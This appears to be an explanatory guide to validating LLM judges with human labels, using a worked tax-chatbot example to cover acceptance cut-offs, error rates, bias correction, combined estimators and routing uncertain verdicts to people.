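Suppose the tax company needs a judge that is right on 90% of answers, and the company considers 80% too low. The company's accountant is right on 95%, and the judge and accountant make their mistakes independently. A good judge then agrees with the accountant on 86% of answers on average, and a poor one on 77%.

If the accountant labels 100 random answers, the number of agreements varies by chance. The probability of exactly k agreements is

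P(k) = [100! / (k! (100 − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(100 − k)

where q is 0.86 for the good judge and 0.77 for the poor one. Adding up the probabilities below the cut-off for the good judge gives the rate of false rejection. Adding up those at or above it for the poor judge gives the rate of false acceptance.

| Agreements required | Good judge rejected | Poor judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 3.6% | 28.1% |
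| 82 of 100 | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| 85 of 100 | 32.3% | 3.3% |
| 328 of 400 (82%) | About 1% | About 1% |

With 100 labels, the company can make one error rare only by making the other common, but with 400 labels both are rare. The error rates in the table depend on the accountant's accuracy. If the accountant were right on only 90% of answers, a cut-off of 82 out of 100 would reject the good judge more than 40% of the time.

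The table also leaves out judges between the two. A judge that is right 85% of the time agrees with the accountant on 81.5% of answers, which is almost exactly the cut-off. It passes about half the time with 100 labels and still about 43% of the time with 400. These odds are acceptable only if the company doesn't much mind whether it ends up with such a judge.

False acceptance becomes more likely if the company tests many judges. Suppose it tests 20 poor versions of a prompt with a cut-off of 85. If the results were independent, at least one version would pass about half the time. The risk is probably lower because the versions would tend to succeed and fail on the same answers, but the company should still test the winning version on new answers.

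#### Error rates when people label the same items

A developer with at least three human labels per item can use a test whose error rates researchers have measured in simulations. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapt the alternative annotator test to cases where different people label different items in *AltRA-Test*. For each item, they draw three human labels, replace one with the judge's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on 300 random resamples of the items. The judge passes if disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. The 10% allowance serves the same purpose as epsilon in the original test.

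In the simulations, a judge counted as good if it made fewer random errors than the human annotators. The test wrongly rejected good judges 12% of the time with 100 items, 6% with 150 and 2% with 200. Judges that were worse than the annotators passed less than 5% of the time at every sample size.

The test treats a judge as inadequate until the data show otherwise and keeps false acceptances below about 5%, so extra items mainly reduce false rejections. The tax company could set its own cut-off the same way. To keep false acceptances below 5%, it would have to require at least 85 agreements out of 100, 165 out of 200 or 323 out of 400. It would then reject a good judge about 32% of the time with 100 labels, 7% with 200 and less than 1% with 400.

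Omar and colleagues also checked their test on photographs with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator. Eight of those passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Choosing the cut-off by cost

The best of the three cut-offs depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose the company tests 100 good judges and 100 poor ones. The next table shows the expected number of errors multiplied by their weight, with the less serious kind given a weight of 1.

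| Cut-off | Equal costs | False acceptance costs 10 | False rejection costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 285 | 64 |
| 82 | **24** | 152 | 115 |
| 85 | 36 | **65** | 326 |

The lowest cost in the last column is 64, for a cut-off of 80. So the company should require 82 agreements if the two errors are equally costly, 85 if a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a false rejection, and 80 if the reverse is true.

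If the company can choose any whole number as the cut-off, it can calculate the best one directly. Each agreement is 0.86/0.77 = 1.12 times as likely with the good judge as with the poor one, and each disagreement is 0.14/0.23 = 0.61 times as likely. Turning one disagreement into an agreement multiplies the odds that the judge is good by 1.12/0.61, or about 1.8. If accepting a poor judge is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best cut-off rises by about four agreements, from 82 to 86, and if the reverse is true it falls to 78.

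The share of good judges among the candidates affects the best cut-off in the same way. If nine out of ten candidates are good and a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the two effects nearly cancel and the best cut-off is again 82. A company unsure of this share can repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

#### Distorted comparisons and missed failures

A false acceptance can put systems in the wrong order, even when the judge is fairly accurate. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how this happens when a judge grades systems that are better than it is. Suppose the judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a system right whenever the system gives the same answer. Systems A and B are both right wherever the judge is right. A is also right on another 5% of the questions and B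 on another 10%, so their true scores are 85% and 90%. The judge marks these extra correct answers wrong and marks the errors it shares with each system right, so A scores 95% and B, the better system, scores 90%.

If a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of a system's answers, the system's score can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 85% agreement, two systems' true scores would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them in the right order. This is the worst case, and a judge with the same error rates for every system would still rank them correctly.

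Real judges don't always treat systems equally. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two LLM judges were lenient on the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Each judge also rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people considered valid alternatives to the expected answer, compared with about 5% of those that people simply marked correct. A model that often finds unexpected solutions would therefore score too low.

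A false acceptance can also hide failures the developer wants to find. The judges Tang and Qu tested missed most of the mislabelled English sentence pairs, and even a panel of three found only about one in nine. A judge that missed harmful answers at this rate would make an unsafe system look safe.

#### Lost coverage

The harm from a false rejection depends on what the company does without the judge. Suppose its chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week, 5% of them bad, and the accountant has time to read 200. Without a judge, nobody reads the other 9,800, and about 490 bad answers reach customers. A judge that catches 90% of bad answers would have stopped about 441 of them. It would also have withheld some good answers, but the company may consider that a minor loss.

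Even the poor judge would catch about 392 of the 490. If the alternative is no check at all, the company may want to set a lower requirement than it would if the judge were replacing an accountant.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

An unsuitable judge can waste the expert time it was supposed to save. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how this happened at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers and pupils. The company uses 21 LLM judges, each looking for one type of failure, such as a mishandled crisis, excessive praise or a truncated answer. Analysts review what the judges flag and decide whether to change the product.

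Over six months, MagicSchool's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. The team had a second model re-examine the flags, and it did not confirm 94% of them. A vendor's upgrade to one judge's underlying model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team had to spend time establishing that the products had not become worse.

False alarms are especially hard to avoid when real failures are rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are seriously bad, a judge that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest sends the analysts 90 real failures and 999 false alarms.

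MagicSchool made three kinds of change, in different combinations for each judge:

- It ran many of the judges up to five times on each answer and flagged the answer only if every run failed it.
- It chose the underlying model separately for each judge.
- It rewrote the grading instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted.

A judge is more lenient if it rejects an answer only when every run fails it. If three runs were independent, and each failed 10% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, all three would agree to fail only 0.1% of the good answers, but also only 73% of the bad ones. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice.

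The team created 570 artificial severe failures, 12 to 79 for each judge, to check that the judges still caught serious problems. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones. The team also used a separate set of 2,482 artificial edge cases to measure how often the judges raised a flag.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the edge cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
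| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

Before the changes, an analyst would have read about 167 flags to find one real failure, compared with about two afterwards.

MagicSchool's selection rule also reflects how serious each of the two errors is. Judges for the most serious problems, such as threats to student safety, had to catch every severe failure in their test set. Among the versions that did, the team preferred the one that raised the fewest flags. A developer can use this approach without quantifying how serious either error is, but has to decide which error to limit first.

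A perfect result on a small test set is only moderate evidence that a judge reliably catches severe failures. A judge that catches 90% of them would catch all 12 in the smallest set 28% of the time, but would almost never catch all 79 in the largest. For a perfect result, Rohlfs and colleagues put the 95% lower bound on the true rate at 73.5% with 12 cases and 95.4% with 79.

The improvement in precision is probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the final versions using the same edge cases it reports results on. The two audits also used different methods, with fixed rules settling some of the earlier flags and people checking all the later ones. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new judges miss. MagicSchool can accept that uncertainty because a separate system moderates live conversations. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule requiring every run to fail would be wrong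 for that system.

### Correcting the judge's results

A company that only wants to know what share of its answers are bad doesn't have to accept or reject a judge outright. It can use an imperfect judge and correct the result. If p is the true share of bad answers, the share that the judge rejects is

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

because the judge rejects some bad answers correctly and some good ones by mistake. Solving for p gives

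p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge rejects 26% of the tax answers, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. Then the share of bad answers, p, is (0.26 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.20. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval.

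The correction can be large. Shen's judge rejected all the bad resolutions and accepted 64.6% of the good ones. It accepted 55.1% of GPT-5.4's resolutions, so the corrected share of good ones would be 0.551 / 0.646 = 85%. This assumes the judge is as strict with resolutions from language models as with those from the older merge tools, which nobody has checked.

Correction also magnifies the uncertainty. The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and the variance of the corrected share is approximately

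[r(1 − r)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × t(1 − t)/m₂] / (s + t − 1)²

r is the observed rate among n judged answers, s is sensitivity, and t is specificity. The accountant has labelled m₁ bad answers and m₂ good ones. The divisor shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse. The table assumes 10,000 judged answers, 20% of them bad, and 200 random answers with human labels.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Variance multiplied by | 95% interval for the corrected share |
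|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 / 0.8² = 1.6 | ±5 points |
| 0.8 | 1 / 0.6² = 2.8 | ±9 points |
| 0.6 | 1 / 0.2² = 25 | ±34 points |

The accountant's 200 labels alone would give an interval of about ±5.5 points. Correcting the best of these judges barely narrows this interval, and correcting either of the other two gives a wider one.

Correction is more useful when the human labels don't come from a random sample of the answers. The company might have labelled a balanced set of good and bad answers, which wouldn't show how common bad answers are. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works in this case, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers being evaluated.

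#### At most twice the labels

Other methods get more out of the same data by combining the human labels with the judge's. They also have a limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make human labels go further than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. In the tax example, 200 human labels could be worth at most about 430 with the judge at 0.9, 270 with the judge at 0.8 and 205 with the judge at 0.6.

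Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the true labels is no higher than the evaluated system's score, so using the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. If only 5% of the tax answers were bad, the chatbot would be right more often than a 90%-accurate judge, and 200 labels combined with the judge would be worth no more than about 270 labels alone. In their experiments on two benchmarks, judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when they were leading models evaluating much weaker ones.

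The limit applies to estimating a system's overall score. A judge that saves few labels for that purpose may still help decide which answers to withhold.

#### When correction makes a comparison worse

A developer comparing two systems could halve the labelling by measuring the judge's error rates on one system and using them for both. Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

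| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw results | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, compared with 1.00 for a judge that guesses. Correcting each model separately avoided the false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

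PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels instead:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

The weight λ gets smaller as the judge gets worse. With a useless judge it is close to 0, and the estimate is just the average of the human labels. In biology, PPI++ was the only method that got the direction of the difference right, though it overestimated its size. Its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly missed the true value.

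Fiedler recommends that developers report sensitivity, specificity and their sum minus one for each system, all with confidence intervals. A low sum or a large difference between systems is a warning, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that sharing a correction between systems is safe. In mathematics, the difference between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still led to a confident wrong answer.

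### Planning human and LLM labels together

If a judge's labels only supplement human ones, the developer must decide how many human labels to collect rather than whether the judge is good enough. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which the judge rates every item and people rate a random subset. The estimate uses the judge's ratings to predict the missing human ones, then corrects those predictions using the errors on the subset. Because the researcher controls which items people rate, the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are poor.

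Suppose a study would need n* human ratings without a judge. With N judge ratings, the number of human ratings it needs is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.70, then n is 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.30), or 65 human ratings.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach. The tax judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has an R² of about 0.53 when 20% of the answers are bad, so the company would need 99 human ratings. If the R² were 0.30, the company would need 145. Adding judge ratings helps less and less, because the number of human ratings, n, never falls below n* × (1 − R²). The company also needs a small pilot study to estimate R².

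People can rate more of the items on which the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best design uses 94 human ratings, 33 in the first half and 61 in the second. Spreading the ratings evenly would take about 101, so the saving is modest. The largest saving in the examples was 12.9%, when the judge was very good on one group and almost useless on the other.

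The available human ratings often don't come from a random sample. The tax company may have labels only for answers that customers complained about. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) extends the approach to such biased samples. One way to get a valid estimate is to model well enough how the labelled items differ from the rest and reweight them accordingly.

These methods all treat the human labels as the truth, so the accountant's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

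### Sending uncertain answers to a person

When the company must decide about each answer, estimating an average doesn't help. The company can instead use the judge where its verdicts are reliable and have the accountant handle the rest.

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of 1,000 answers, with 96% accuracy on the 700 where its confidence is highest and 76% on the other 300. If an accountant who is right 95% of the time judges those 300 instead, the combined accuracy is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 95.7%. A judge that fails a 95% requirement on its own can therefore be part of a process that meets it, with the accountant reviewing 300 answers instead of 1,000.

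This works only if the judge's confidence reflects its accuracy. Jung, Brahman and Choi (*Trust or Escalate*, 2024) found that models' own confidence figures were too high. They got better results with simulated annotators, prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the probabilities it gave to each verdict.

Their method then sets the confidence threshold as follows:

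1. Collect human labels for a calibration set, in this case 500 items.
2. Start with a very high threshold and find how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for that disagreement rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the permitted rate.

If a model's confidence in its verdict is below the threshold, the item goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model meets its threshold, the item gets no automatic verdict.

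In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the target was 90% agreement with people. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every item, it never reached the target in 1,000 random splits of the data. The new method reached it in 90.8% of the splits, but judged only 55.7% of the items. A version without step 3, which used only GPT-4 Turbo and the observed disagreement rate, reached it in 47.5% of the splits. A judge will likewise miss its cut-off about half the time if a company sets the cut-off exactly at the expected score.

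These models are old, and a current judge could probably handle more of the items. The calibration would still apply only to items similar to those used for calibration. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a judge could meet the 90% target while getting most answers about one obscure tax exception wrong.

Stronger models may also repeat a weaker one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper automatic judge was confident and wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer. Checking for disagreement between judges would therefore have missed most of these errors, although in *CulturalRiddles* disagreement pointed to answers that people also found hard to score.

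The company should therefore have its accountant check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well as all the uncertain ones.

### What is possible with no human labels

All these methods need at least some human labels, and many developers have none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human expert to validate the judge, and that the median number of experts was three.

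Without labels, the company can still assume a plausible range for the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge rejects 26% of answers, and the company believes that its sensitivity and specificity both lie between 0.85 and 0.95. The correction formula then gives a true share of bad answers between 14% and 26%. That may be enough to show that the chatbot isn't ready for customers, but not to tell whether a new version has improved by three percentage points. The estimate is also only as reliable as the company's grounds for the sensitivity and specificity it assumed.

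The overall rejection rate alone puts an upper limit on the share of good answers a judge rejects, as long as the judge rejects bad answers at least as often as good ones. The overall rate is a weighted average of the judge's rejection rates for good and bad answers, so the rate for good answers can't be higher than the overall rate. If such a judge rejects 1% of all answers, it wrongly rejects at most 1% of the good ones. The company can use this limit to predict how many false alarms its accountant might have to read.

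The same figure doesn't measure how many bad answers the judge misses. To measure that, the company would need artificial failures like MagicSchool's, which test only whether the judge catches the kinds of failure somebody thought to create.

The company can also limit the harm from the judge's mistakes by using it to choose which 200 of the week's 10,000 answers the accountant reads, rather than to withhold answers. Even if the judge were useless, the accountant would find about as many bad answers as in a random selection. Each answer the accountant reads also gets a human label. Suppose the company picks 60 of the 200 at random from the answers the judge passed. If the accountant finds nothing wrong with any of them, the accountant would probably fail no more than about 5% of all the answers the judge passed.
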